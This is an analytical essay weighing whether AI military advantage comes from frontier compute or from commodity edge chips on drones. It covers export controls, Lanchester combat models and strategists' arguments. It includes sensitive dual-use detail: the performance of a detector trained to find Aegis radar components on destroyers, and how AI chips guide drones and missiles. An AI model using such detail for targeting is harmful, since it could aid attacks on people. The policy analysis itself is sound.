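# Frontier Compute or Commodity Hardware: Where AI-Enabled Military Advantage Comes From

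## Frontier chips, commodity chips and where each sits in a military system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find targets in images, sort intelligence, plan strikes and steer weapons. All of this runs on chips, and analysts disagree about which chips matter most. Some hold that AI decides battles through cheap processors, cameras and small models aboard large numbers of drones. Others hold that the decisive resource is frontier compute, the large clusters of advanced data-centre chips on which companies train and run the most capable models. A government that accepts the first view will spend on drones and their parts, while one that accepts the second will build data centres and try to keep the best chips away from its rivals.

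### Training, inference and the chips that do them

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the model many examples, measures how wrong each output is and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained model with its parameters fixed. For example, engineers train a target-recognition model on many labelled pictures of vehicles. At inference, the model receives a new video frame and returns a box around a probable tank, with a score for how likely it is to be one.

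Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) became the standard chips for both because they do huge numbers of simple operations side by side, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains. Training a leading language model occupies many thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and they have to exchange data constantly. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of that computation, although a busy service runs enough of them to add up to a great deal. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, adds that turning a general model into a military tool for logistics or target recognition takes long rounds of experiment, which also need plenty of hardware.

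Edge inference means running a model on the drone or vehicle itself, without a link to a data centre. It needs different hardware and has a much tighter power budget. Dotterrer warns that a model can perform superbly in a Virginia data centre and be useless to a unit whose equipment cannot run it.

### Three classes of hardware

Arguments about military AI often divide chips into expensive and cheap, which groups together two kinds of cheap hardware that have little in common except being easy to buy.

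The most powerful chips are data-centre accelerators, a market dominated by the American company Nvidia. For its H200 accelerator, Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of very fast memory, a power draw of up to 700 watts and a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second (TOPS). The company supplies it for servers that hold four or eight of the chips, with links that move 900 gigabytes a second. The H200 dates from late 2023 and Nvidia's later Blackwell chips have surpassed it, but it is a convenient reference point because much of the recent dispute over exports to China has been about it.

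Edge modules are small, complete computers for robots, smart cameras and other machines that have to process images locally. Nvidia's Jetson Orin family is the best-known example. Ditty (2022), in *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip*, reported that the family offers up to 275 TOPS and 64 gigabytes of memory and draws 10 to 60 watts.

Every drone also needs microcontrollers, radio chips and image sensors, though none of these parts could run a large AI model. A microcontroller is a tiny computer on a single chip that repeats a fixed job, such as keeping a drone level. Radio chips carry the pilot's commands to the drone and video back, and the image sensor turns light into a picture. Most of these are mature-node chips. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer processes and denser circuits. Mature usually means 28 nanometres or larger.

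| Hardware | Manufacturing node | Power | Memory | Price | Status under US export rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre accelerator: Nvidia H200 | TSMC 4N | Up to 700 W | 141 GB | Nvidia lists none | Licence needed for China; Nvidia no longer ships it there |
| Large edge module: Jetson AGX Orin 64GB | Samsung 8 nm | Up to 60 W | 64 GB | $2,999 | On open civilian sale, China included; licence needed for Russia |
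| Small edge module: Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | Samsung 8 nm | 7–25 W | 8 GB | $399 | Same as the larger module |
| Microcontrollers, radio chips, image sensors | Commonly 28 nm or larger | Milliwatts to a few watts | Kilobytes to a few megabytes (microcontrollers) | Cents to tens of dollars | Many at the lowest control level; licence needed for Russia for listed types |

The power and memory figures for the H200 and the Jetsons, and the process node for the Orin, come from Nvidia. The H200's process node comes from a weaker source, a hardware catalogue entry titled *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The figures in the bottom row are rough orders of magnitude because that class includes thousands of parts from many makers.

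The table's Jetson prices are for orders of a thousand or more and date from July 2026, when Nvidia raised the price of the small module by a third and the large one by 88 percent. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reported that observers suspected memory costs were the cause. The developer kit, the version for hobbyists and engineers, went from $499 at its 2023 launch to $249 and then up to $399, according to JetsonHacks' *August 2026 Newsletter* (2026). The kit is still very easy to buy, and Nvidia's *Jetson Orin Nano Super Developer Kit* listing directs buyers to Amazon.

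NVIDIA's *Jetson FAQ* (about 2023) puts the whole Jetson family in export class 5A992.C, a category for mass-market goods with encryption, and lists China among the regions of sale. But every item on the US control list needs a licence for export to Russia, according to Mondaq's *Current State of US Export Controls in Response to the Russian Federation's* (2025). Some resellers add their own conditions, such as Waveshare, whose *N-VIDIA Jetson Orin Nano AI Development Module* page excludes Russian buyers and any military use. US policy on exporting the H200 to China has moved from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping the chip there, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

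The Jetson Orin is commodity hardware in the commercial sense, since it is cheap compared with an accelerator and almost anyone can order one, but it is not a mature-node chip. Samsung makes the processor on an 8-nanometre process, and only a handful of companies in the world can manufacture at that level. A country that lost access to foreign suppliers could keep making flight controllers in its older plants, but it would struggle to replace the Orin. The supply chain also involves several countries, as Nvidia gives "China or USA" as the origin of most Orin modules and Samsung is a South Korean company. Evidence that Jetsons win battles therefore supports the case for cheap hardware, but it is of little use in judging whether old chipmaking technology is enough.

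*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), which argues that US policy overrates training compute, puts the Jetson Orin at roughly 14 times less powerful than the H200. That matches the ratio of the H200's 3,958 TOPS to the 275 TOPS of the top Orin module, so it holds for that module only. The Orin Nano peaks at 67 TOPS in its fastest mode, which makes the ratio about 59. Memory can matter more than speed, because the model has to fit. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which barely fits on one H200 and is more than twice what the largest Orin holds, though engineers can compress models considerably. Comparing single chips also understates the gap between the module on a drone and the hardware used to train a frontier model, which is many thousands of accelerators in one building.

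### One strike, three places of computing

When a drone that can recognise its target carries out a strike, the computing behind it happens in three places, and the first part is finished long before take-off.

Engineers train both small and large models in data centres, but the recognition model that runs on a drone takes relatively little compute to train. Gupta and Reddie describe the Ukrainian military using models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on Jetson Orins. Suitable training images for such a model can be harder to obtain than processors. The same paper mentions *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a detector to identify radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. Unlike the drone's model, the large general-purpose models that summarise reports and answer staff officers' questions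 need frontier compute.

At the command post, staff combine satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports. Models flag likely targets, check them against other sources and help match each one with a unit that can reach it. The US military does this with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. The processors may be in the post or hundreds of miles away. Dotterrer expects models in data centres owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google to power many of the US military's AI tools. He distinguishes these from applications that must run on ships, in aircraft and at forward bases, where an enemy can jam the connection. Frontier compute can therefore affect a battle directly through the command post, as long as the connection works.

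The drone uses far less computing power. Its image sensor supplies the frames, an edge module (if there is one) runs the recogniser, and a microcontroller keeps the aircraft steady. An accelerator drawing around 700 watts would be too heavy and would drain the battery too fast. A human pilot may fly most of the route by radio. Edge inference matters most in terminal guidance, when software steers the drone over the last stretch of flight, often after jamming has cut the radio link.

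Larger weapons use the same parts. Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin NX, a mid-range module, inside a Russian S-71M, an air-launched missile with a range of 300 kilometres. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*, analysts think the module probably processes images from a Chinese-made optical unit and corrects the missile's course until impact. OODA Loop's *Ukraine Says Nvidia Jetson Gear Found in Russian S-71M Missile* reports that, according to Ukraine, the missile contained some 35 electronic components that should have been under export control.

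### What counts as an advantage

A resource gives one side a military advantage only if it works in the field and the other side lacks it or uses it less effectively.

Both Ukraine and Russia have the Jetson module, so it may make each side's weapons more accurate without giving either an advantage under this definition. If one side does come out ahead, the reason must be something else, such as more drones, better training data, faster software updates or more skilful crews. Under the same definition, a frontier cluster that no rival can match gives no military advantage until its output reaches a headquarters or a weapon and changes what happens there.

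Dotterrer compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can withhold it. In AI, he argues, ideas spread between countries within weeks or months and the hardware is on the market, so the advantage goes to whoever puts a capability into service first. This assumes that advanced chips are too widely available for governments to withhold them as they do enriched uranium. Those who think frontier compute is decisive dispute that assumption, and the disagreement has shaped US policy for several years.

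### From the AI triad to the chip controls

In 2020 Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University, described modern AI as the product of data, algorithms and compute, which he called the AI triad. According to Gupta and Reddie, who are critical of what policymakers made of the idea, Buchanan considered data overrated as a strategic choke point. He thought compute gave the United States lasting leverage because advanced chips come from a small number of suppliers. Officials can also inspect a chip and license its sale, which they cannot do with an algorithm. Research at Baidu and OpenAI had meanwhile found that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power, which made compute look like the most important part of the triad as well as the easiest to control.

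On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department introduced controls consistent with this reasoning. They covered advanced computing chips, the computers and supercomputers that contain them, and some chipmaking equipment. Gupta and Reddie note that the department used total processing power and the speed of the connections between chips to decide which chips to control. Those are the properties that make an accelerator useful in a large cluster, and a Jetson has little of either.

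The stated purpose of the controls was military. In a follow-up rule a year later, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the department wrote that China wanted advanced chips and supercomputers for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at the think tank Defense Priorities, thought a later round of controls, in December 2024, was aimed at AI that processes large amounts of information quickly, speeds up battlefield responses and shortens weapons development. In Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024), she judged that those controls would not stop anything on track for 2027 and that the likely target was capabilities due around 2035. If she is right, the controls concern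 the data centres and command posts of the next decade and have little to do with the drones flying now.

The same department has targeted cheap components in its controls on Russia. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) worked with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom on the *Common High Priority List* (2024), which names 50 types of goods that Russia seeks for its weapons. The top tiers contain integrated circuits and radio modules with wide civilian uses. Thompson Hine's *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High Priority Items* (2023) points out that these parts have also turned up in Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 49 to Entity List for Sending Microelectronics to Russia* (2023), when BIS blacklisted 49 companies in October 2023 for shipping such circuits to Russia, it said the Russians needed them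 for "precision guidance systems in the missiles and drones".

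## The case that cheap hardware in large numbers decides

People who think cheap hardware decides battles often treat two arguments as one, though either could be true without the other. The first is that the AI that matters most in combat is small enough to run on parts that anyone can buy. The second is that a force with many cheap, accurate weapons will beat a force with a few excellent ones.

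### Narrow tasks and small models

Gupta and Reddie make the software argument most fully in *The LLM Mirage*. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it, so that restricting computing power is enough to prevent misuse.

They write that the most consequential military uses of AI in a contest between great powers are target recognition, combining data from several sensors, calculating flight paths and assessing damage straight after a strike. These are narrow tasks. A model that finds tanks in video does not need to know history or write code.

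Narrow tasks need only small models, such as the Ukrainian recognisers with millions of parameters. Drone recognisers all fall far below the figures in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and described the models it covered as having at least tens of billions of parameters.

The hardware for small models is sold on the open market, so a rival needs only enough capability to exploit a weakness in US forces and does not have to match American data centres. Those forces depend heavily on aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and other costly platforms. If a weapon worth thousands of dollars can reliably destroy one worth millions, repeated losses wear down the richer side. Gupta and Reddie therefore think a small model that improves a drone's chance of destroying its target can matter more than a vastly larger general-purpose one.

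Gupta and Reddie conclude that training compute is a poor measure of military danger, because a threshold based on it misses dangerous systems trained with less compute and includes harmless ones trained with more. Such a threshold is also easy to give up in negotiations, because the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. The Commerce Department issued a worldwide framework for chip and model exports in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie would rather test what a system can do on the hardware it would use.

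This conclusion is narrower than the view that cheap hardware decides battles. A compute threshold may well miss dangerous small models, but large models could still add a great deal to military power. Gupta and Reddie say they do not claim compute is irrelevant, and their list of dangerous abilities includes finding unknown software flaws and designing toxic molecules, which a tank recogniser cannot do. They also point out that Chinese firms trained two leading language models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export rules. Those chips were still data-centre accelerators, so the example shows a weakness in the rules but does little to support the case for cheap hardware.

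### Finding the radar on a destroyer

Their other example is the *Zhousidun* dataset of warship pictures, which researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found in August 2023 on Roboflow, a website where people share training images. It contains 608 pictures from media outlets, Google Earth and other public sources. Most show American *Arleigh Burke*-class destroyers, with boxes drawn around the radars and missile launchers of the Aegis air-defence system. The account name suggested a link to ShanghaiTech University, but in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) could not tell whether a navy scientist or an undergraduate had compiled the dataset.

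They trained a detector on the dataset to see how well it would perform. They used YOLOv8, a publicly available model that industry favours because it is fast and runs on small devices. They trained it with 557 images on ten Nvidia P100s, data-centre chips from 2016, and kept another 51 images for testing. Based on the size of the detector and the number of images, a rough estimate for the whole run is 10¹⁷ operations, about a billionth of the threshold in the executive order.

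The detector scored 0.926 on the 51 test images, on a scale from 0 to 1 where missed targets and false alarms lower the score. Gupta and colleagues then built a computer-generated scene of a destroyer at sea, viewed from the angles of a small drone and a satellite. The score fell to 0.45. The detector found only 26 percent of the components, although 87 percent of its detections were correct. It found 18 percent from nearly overhead, as a satellite would see the ship.

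Gupta and colleagues thought it unlikely that any military would field such a model, but they thought that adding a small set of real photographs to the public ones could make it a powerful detector. The experiment is good evidence that someone who wants a warship detector will run short of suitable pictures long before computing power, but much weaker evidence that a cheap detector already works against warships.

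### Precise mass

The best-known phrase in the argument about numbers is "precise mass", Michael Horowitz's term for large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. Horowitz is a political scientist who worked on force development at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. In *Stealth and Scale*, Horowitz and Schwartz (2024) explain why this combination is new. In the Second World War, fewer than 20 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. The United States later improved accuracy by buying guided weapons and the satellites and aircraft to find targets for them, but this equipment was so expensive that the country chose to have less of it, and few others could afford to do the same.

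Better manufacturing, commercial satellites, wider knowledge of guidance and progress in AI have since enabled much poorer forces to strike accurately. By the end of 2024 Ukraine, with the world's 57th-largest economy, could make four million drones a year. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that Iran's Shahed attack drone is so cheap that its users can afford a success rate of 10 or 20 percent.

Davis (2025), a US Army colonel, argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that war is changing because computing and sensors are becoming cheaper and lighter. He calculates that a GPS receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what the Army's portable set cost in 1980. He also compares the Javelin anti-tank missile with first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a live video feed. An army can buy more than 130 of these drones for the price of one Javelin, so even if only one drone in ten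 succeeds, the same money buys 13 successes.

Horowitz and Schwartz want the United States to buy both cheap and expensive weapons, because they do not think cheap ones win by themselves. Submarines and stealthy aircraft can survive as long as the enemy cannot locate them, and a swarm can exhaust air defences so that an expensive missile reaches the main target. Horowitz argued for precise mass again, this time to the US Navy, in a May 2026 article for War on the Rocks.

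In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, say that large numbers of cheap unmanned systems could let the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces, though they see multiple obstacles inside the Pentagon. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that Western countries put too much faith in machines as a substitute for large numbers of soldiers, and that wars fought with machines will be easier to start, harder to finish and no more cost-efficient.

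### Lanchester's square law

How much quality can numbers overcome? The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out an answer for air combat in 1916, and MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives a short derivation. Suppose that a red force has R units and a green force has G. Each red unit destroys r green units in a given time, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

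dR/dt = −gG  and  dG/dt = −rR

Each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it and how effective they are. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives:

rR² − gG² = constant

The left side keeps its starting value for the whole battle. If that value is positive, R can never reach zero, so only green can be wiped out. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because each extra aircraft adds to its own side's fire and gives the enemy another target to divide its fire among.

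RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) applies this law to AI. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. In the report's central example, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, one side has 300 aircraft with a 9 to 1 edge in quality, and the other has 950 simpler ones.

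The better aircraft score 9 × 300² = 810,000. The cheaper ones score 950² = 902,500, so they win. The margin is thin because 900 cheaper aircraft, three times as many, would only cancel the 9 to 1 edge. The winners finish with the square root of the difference between the scores, or about 304 aircraft, after losing 646 to destroy 300.

The 9 to 1 figure comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had about that advantage over the American P-51D Mustang. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND analysts suggest that this is about the largest edge anyone could have over a sophisticated opponent. But The Strategist's *Geek of the week* (2013) reports that an earlier RAND model of an air war over Taiwan gave the American F-22 an edge of 27 to 1 over Chinese aircraft of the time.

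### What an equal budget buys

The RAND report estimates that China's J-20, a crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force could store it for years like a missile. At that ratio, 950 robotic aircraft cost as much as about 202 crewed fighters. The price of 300 fighters would buy 1,410 robotic aircraft. Under the square law, they would score 1,988,100 and beat the fighters with about 1,085 aircraft left.

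In general, the cheaper side wins on an equal budget if the square of the cost ratio is larger than the quality ratio. With a cost ratio of 4.7, the crewed fighter would have to be more than about 22 times as effective to win. An edge of nine falls well short, but the F-22's modelled edge of 27 would be enough. According to ScienceBlog, a side relying on numbers used to have to spend more in total than its opponent. With robotic aircraft, the larger force could also be the cheaper one.

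This arithmetic combines a quality ratio for two fighters from 1945 with a cost ratio for a J-20 and a robot that no one has tested against it in war. In ScienceBlog's version of the example, both sides' aircraft are autonomous. If the better aircraft also has no pilot, it becomes cheaper and the cost ratio may shrink. If that ratio falls below three, the side with a 9 to 1 quality advantage wins on an equal budget, even under the square law.

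### When numbers count for less

The square law also assumes that both forces are exposed and that every unit can directly target the enemy, as *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) notes. If only a few aircraft can engage at a time, the rest of a large force adds nothing until it can engage. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) shows that the square law becomes a linear law as fighting changes from all against all to one against one.

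Under the linear law, strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, rather than by numbers squared. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out that a modest increase in numbers then no longer makes up for poor quality. The 300 better aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300 = 2,700, so the cheaper force needs 2,700 aircraft to match them. The table applies both laws to the same example, using RAND's cost ratio.

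| Cheap aircraft | Cost relative to 300 crewed fighters | Result under the square law | Result under the linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 67% | Cheap side wins with about 304 left | Better side wins with about 194 left |
| 1,410 | 100% | Cheap side wins with about 1,085 left | Better side wins with about 143 left |
| 2,700 | 191% | Cheap side wins with about 2,546 left | Both sides destroy each other |

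With equal budgets, the side with cheap hardware therefore wins comfortably under one law and loses under the other. Which law applies matters more than any plausible error in the cost estimate.

A skilled opponent will try to avoid a square-law battle. MacKay shows that splitting a force into equal groups and fighting them one after another divides its strength by the number of groups. If the 950 aircraft arrive in two waves of 475, their combined score drops to 451,250, and the better side wins with about 200 of its 300 aircraft left. The 1,410 would lose if they arrived in three waves. A cheap force therefore has to arrive together, which takes planning and communications that an enemy can disrupt. MacKay adds that a small, highly effective force surrounded by targets may kill very quickly while the larger force struggles to use its numbers. The linear comparison then applies to at least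 the early part of the battle, though the small force may still lose.

Historical battles do not fit the square law well. MacKay reports weak fits for the tank battle at Kursk and the Ardennes campaign, and one analysis of many battles implied that numbers count for even less than under the linear law. Estimates vary so much between battles that he considers such models of little use for predicting any particular battle.

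The Battle of Britain is a closer comparison, since Lanchester had aircraft in mind. Under the square law, German losses should have risen with the number of British fighters. In *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, Johnson and MacKay (2011) found that the number of German sorties best explained German losses, which rose almost in proportion to it. Sending more aircraft seems to have given the defenders more targets. In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014) studied this battle and the air war over the Falklands, among others, and concluded that defenders can be effective without large numbers if they deter several attackers at once.

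The older Taiwan model gives more support to the case for larger numbers. The Strategist reports that American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average almost five times as effective as Chinese ones, but China flew about 3.7 times as many sorties on the first day and won many of the simulations. The square of 3.7 is nearly 14, so the square law predicts a Chinese win and the linear law does not. However, these were simulations, and much of China's numerical lead came from missile attacks on its opponents' airbases.

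### Drones as salvos

Many of the drones in Ukraine make one-way attacks, so unlike fighters, they can't return to fight again. Davis argues that Lanchester's equations suit continuous gunfire, while drones resemble missiles, which arrive in salvos that a defender can shoot down. He prefers the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who studied missile combat between ships. In Hughes's equations, damage depends on how many more weapons arrive than the defender can intercept.

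That produces a threshold. If a defence can stop 100 drones, an attack by 110 lands ten hits and an attack by 200 lands a hundred. Numbers still matter a great deal, but the attacker's advantage comes from overwhelming the defence at one moment rather than from the square law. Hughes also found that a weaker fleet that spreads out and strikes first can destroy a stronger one. Davis combines the two models, arguing that troops should stay dispersed while enemy drones and sensors are active and concentrate, following Lanchester's laws, only after suppressing them.

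According to the RAND report, cheap equipment should also help forces hide. AI could direct swarms of decoys, send false radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. Extra processing power cannot guarantee that data from many sensors will be combined in time, according to ScienceBlog, so a side with far more computing power could still fail to find its opponent.

### What AI adds to numbers

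These equations account for the size and effectiveness of each force but not for the chips it uses, so a victory by the larger force does not by itself show that AI on cheap hardware caused it.

AI could make each drone more effective, for instance through better terminal guidance. If only one side has it and its drones become twice as effective, the gain is equivalent to having 41 percent more drones under the square law and twice as many under the linear law. If both sides gain equally from the same module, the side that would have won without it still wins, but sooner.

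AI can also replace pilots, and RAND's cost saving depends on software that can fly a fighter in combat. But such an aircraft is not commodity hardware. ScienceBlog puts the price of an American F-35 at about $80 million, so an aircraft costing 4.7 times less would still cost about $17 million. It could carry a far more powerful processor than a Jetson, and its software might take a lot of compute to train. The RAND example supports buying large numbers of aircraft, which someone who thinks military advantage comes from frontier compute could also accept.

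The millions of small drones in Ukraine are commodity hardware, but many of them need little AI. Davis wrote in 2025 that most drones relied on a ground station for machine learning. He also found that using more drones currently requires more people to handle, repair and update them. Much of what these drones achieve may therefore be due to factories and crews.

The two arguments are in some tension, because an edge module costs money that could buy more drones. The more numbers matter, the more AI has to improve each drone to be worth its price. If a drone costs $400, adding a $399 Jetson roughly doubles the price, so a fixed budget buys about half as many. Under the linear law, the module is worth buying if it makes each drone more than about twice as effective, but under the square law it has to make each one more than about four times as effective.

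## The case that frontier training compute decides

Large numbers of cheap aircraft still need software, intelligence and plans. People who think frontier compute decides wars expect the most capable AI models to supply all three better and faster than a rival can. They make four independent arguments. The strongest model could put its owner ahead in every kind of military work at once. The chips needed to train it could be scarce enough for governments to withhold. A country with more chips could run more AI analysts and planners, even if its rival had equally good models. And frontier models could speed up weapons research and write the software that cheap drones run.

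### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes the broadest claim, that millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields would probably be any nation's dominant source of military and economic power. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Two years later, *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested that, of 100 million such geniuses, 10 million each could work on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence, with plenty left for general science. Amodei thinks a country three years behind might resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

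The lead would be broad because the same model does all the jobs. Existing models provide some evidence for this. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), observes that frontier models have tended to get better at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, the developer that reaches one important capability first will also be first to many others.

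The size of the lead is much more speculative. Amodei makes his claim conditional on AI soon becoming something close to the country of geniuses, which he considers likely if models keep improving with computing power for another year or two. His comparison also requires three years of AI progress to be worth centuries of older military progress. In Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future*, Paul Scharre (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's finding that in land wars from 1956 to 1992, the average gap between the two sides' military technology was under three years. Scharre concludes that methods matter more than the newest equipment.

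Anthropic hopes for a shorter lead than Amodei's three years. Its *2028* (2026) describes two possible versions of that year. In the one Anthropic prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so a major advance released in the United States in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China still gains the military advantage because it puts them to use faster. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at at least several months.

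A lead of a year or two helps only a force that can exploit it in that time. Anthropic expects a government to field new abilities in targeting or swarm coordination "in weeks, not years". It cites DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles as evidence that China's armed forces already buy commercial AI. That purchase shows interest, but it doesn't show that the swarms work well or that China fielded them in weeks. An early lead can also be lost, as in Scharre's example of Britain, which was the first country to innovate with aircraft carriers but gave naval aviation to the Royal Air Force and fell behind Japan and the United States.

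Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that American military leadership may depend on winning at the frontier (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). But he also said that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that its shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times as large. Even powerful AI would need factories to produce drones, and Chhabra thinks China's industrial advantage could leave it far better placed to use such AI for military mobilisation.

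Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells frontier models, including to the US government, and the chip controls it supports hold back its Chinese competitors. Chhabra points out that the company gave up some near-term profit in September 2025, when it stopped serving firms with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based.

### Chips as uranium

A lead in models lasts longer if rivals cannot get the means to build their own. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips with uranium. They expect advanced chips to give states the kind of power that uranium gave in the nuclear era, when states that secured it could enforce rules, negotiate treaties and limit the spread of the bomb. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which sells data and AI software to the US military.

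The paper applies this comparison mainly to terrorists and small pariah states, because it assumes that China will have a serious AI programme whatever the United States does. To restrain major powers, it relies on the threat of sabotage, an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres.

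Chhabra argued for withholding chips from China. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in the AI competition that the United States can control. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made roughly a hundred times as many of them. Together, those figures suggest a gap of about 400 to 1 in annual output of computing power. The analysis that Anthropic cited five months later gives a much smaller gap of 25 to 1, with Huawei producing 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but it leaves out every other chipmaker on both sides.

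Neither ratio measures the compute Chinese developers can use, since these developers also import chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That advantage is large, but far smaller than the difference in production.

The uranium comparison holds only if a country without the chips can't get the benefit some other way. Unlike uranium, a trained model is a file that can be copied. Anyone who steals it avoids the cost of training, and distillation can reproduce some of a model's abilities without a theft. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this and want much stronger protection for model files. Chips would then limit who can train a new frontier model or run one at scale, but a country short of chips could still have a good model.

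If data centres are as easy to sabotage as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, a military advantage based on frontier compute is fragile because it depends on a few enormous buildings. A million drones in scattered depots would be harder to destroy. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of sabotage and proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead.

### More chips, more analysts

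Scharre argues that compute can give a military an advantage even if its models are no better than the enemy's. He thinks the United States and China are close to parity, with Chinese models a few months behind, and that every military will soon have access to similar tools. But running advanced models for millions of users takes a lot of hardware, so he likens a country's total computing power to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. He wants the Pentagon to count its AI chips as carefully as it counts ships and aircraft, and to track how much its staff use AI.

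Scharre writes about total compute in general, while Hendrycks and colleagues put it in terms of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own. Power, they write, will depend on how capable the agents are and on how many chips are available to run them. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this as "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. As a rough formula:

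number of military agents = total compute × share given to the military ÷ compute per agent

If two countries have equal models and give equal shares of their compute to military work, the one with 11 times the compute can run 11 times as many agents. But if the United States gave 1 percent of its compute, China could match it by giving 11 percent. If Chinese models also needed only a third as much compute per agent, less than 4 percent would be enough. For this reason, Pruet and colleagues suggest also measuring how long a government would need to redirect civilian computing in an emergency.

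The value of an extra agent is also unclear. Work that divides easily, such as reading intercepted messages or checking software for flaws, should benefit from having many agents. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could in a single day produce several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet they wrote in February 2026 that output on this scale was not changing the foundations of national power, because either the models were too weak or nobody had found the right way to use them. That judgment deserves some weight because it comes from OpenAI, which would profit if the opposite were true. The paper leaves open whether computing capacity will become a decisive national resource.

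Amodei's essay offers a more recent reason to think models have crossed that line. In April 2026 it became clear how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities, and he regards this as proof that AI is now a strategically important tool. Pruet and colleagues also allow for a long delay before organisations learn to use a new technology. Factory owners, for example, at first used electricity just to replace a central steam engine, and gained much less than they could have.

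Extra compute might also produce no advantage for a long time and then a sudden one. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap, a move that looks attractive until someone examines its consequences far enough ahead. A planner who can see five steps ahead will fall into a trap that only becomes visible at the sixth, and seeing one step further would avoid it. But if there are ten options at every step and the planner checks them all, each further step takes ten times as much computing, so an elevenfold advantage adds only about one step. A good model would discard most options early and see further with the same computing, but this takes a better model as well as more chips. War is also much harder to predict than a board game, so the sixth step may be guesswork for both sides.

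This argument for frontier compute depends less on future inventions than the others do. The Maven Smart System already uses large language models, and Scharre thinks the campaign against Iran was probably their first significant use in battle. But he believes the force that adopts AI first will benefit more than the country that invents it. On that view, compute is necessary but not sufficient. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told the OpenAI researchers much the same thing, comparing the military to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

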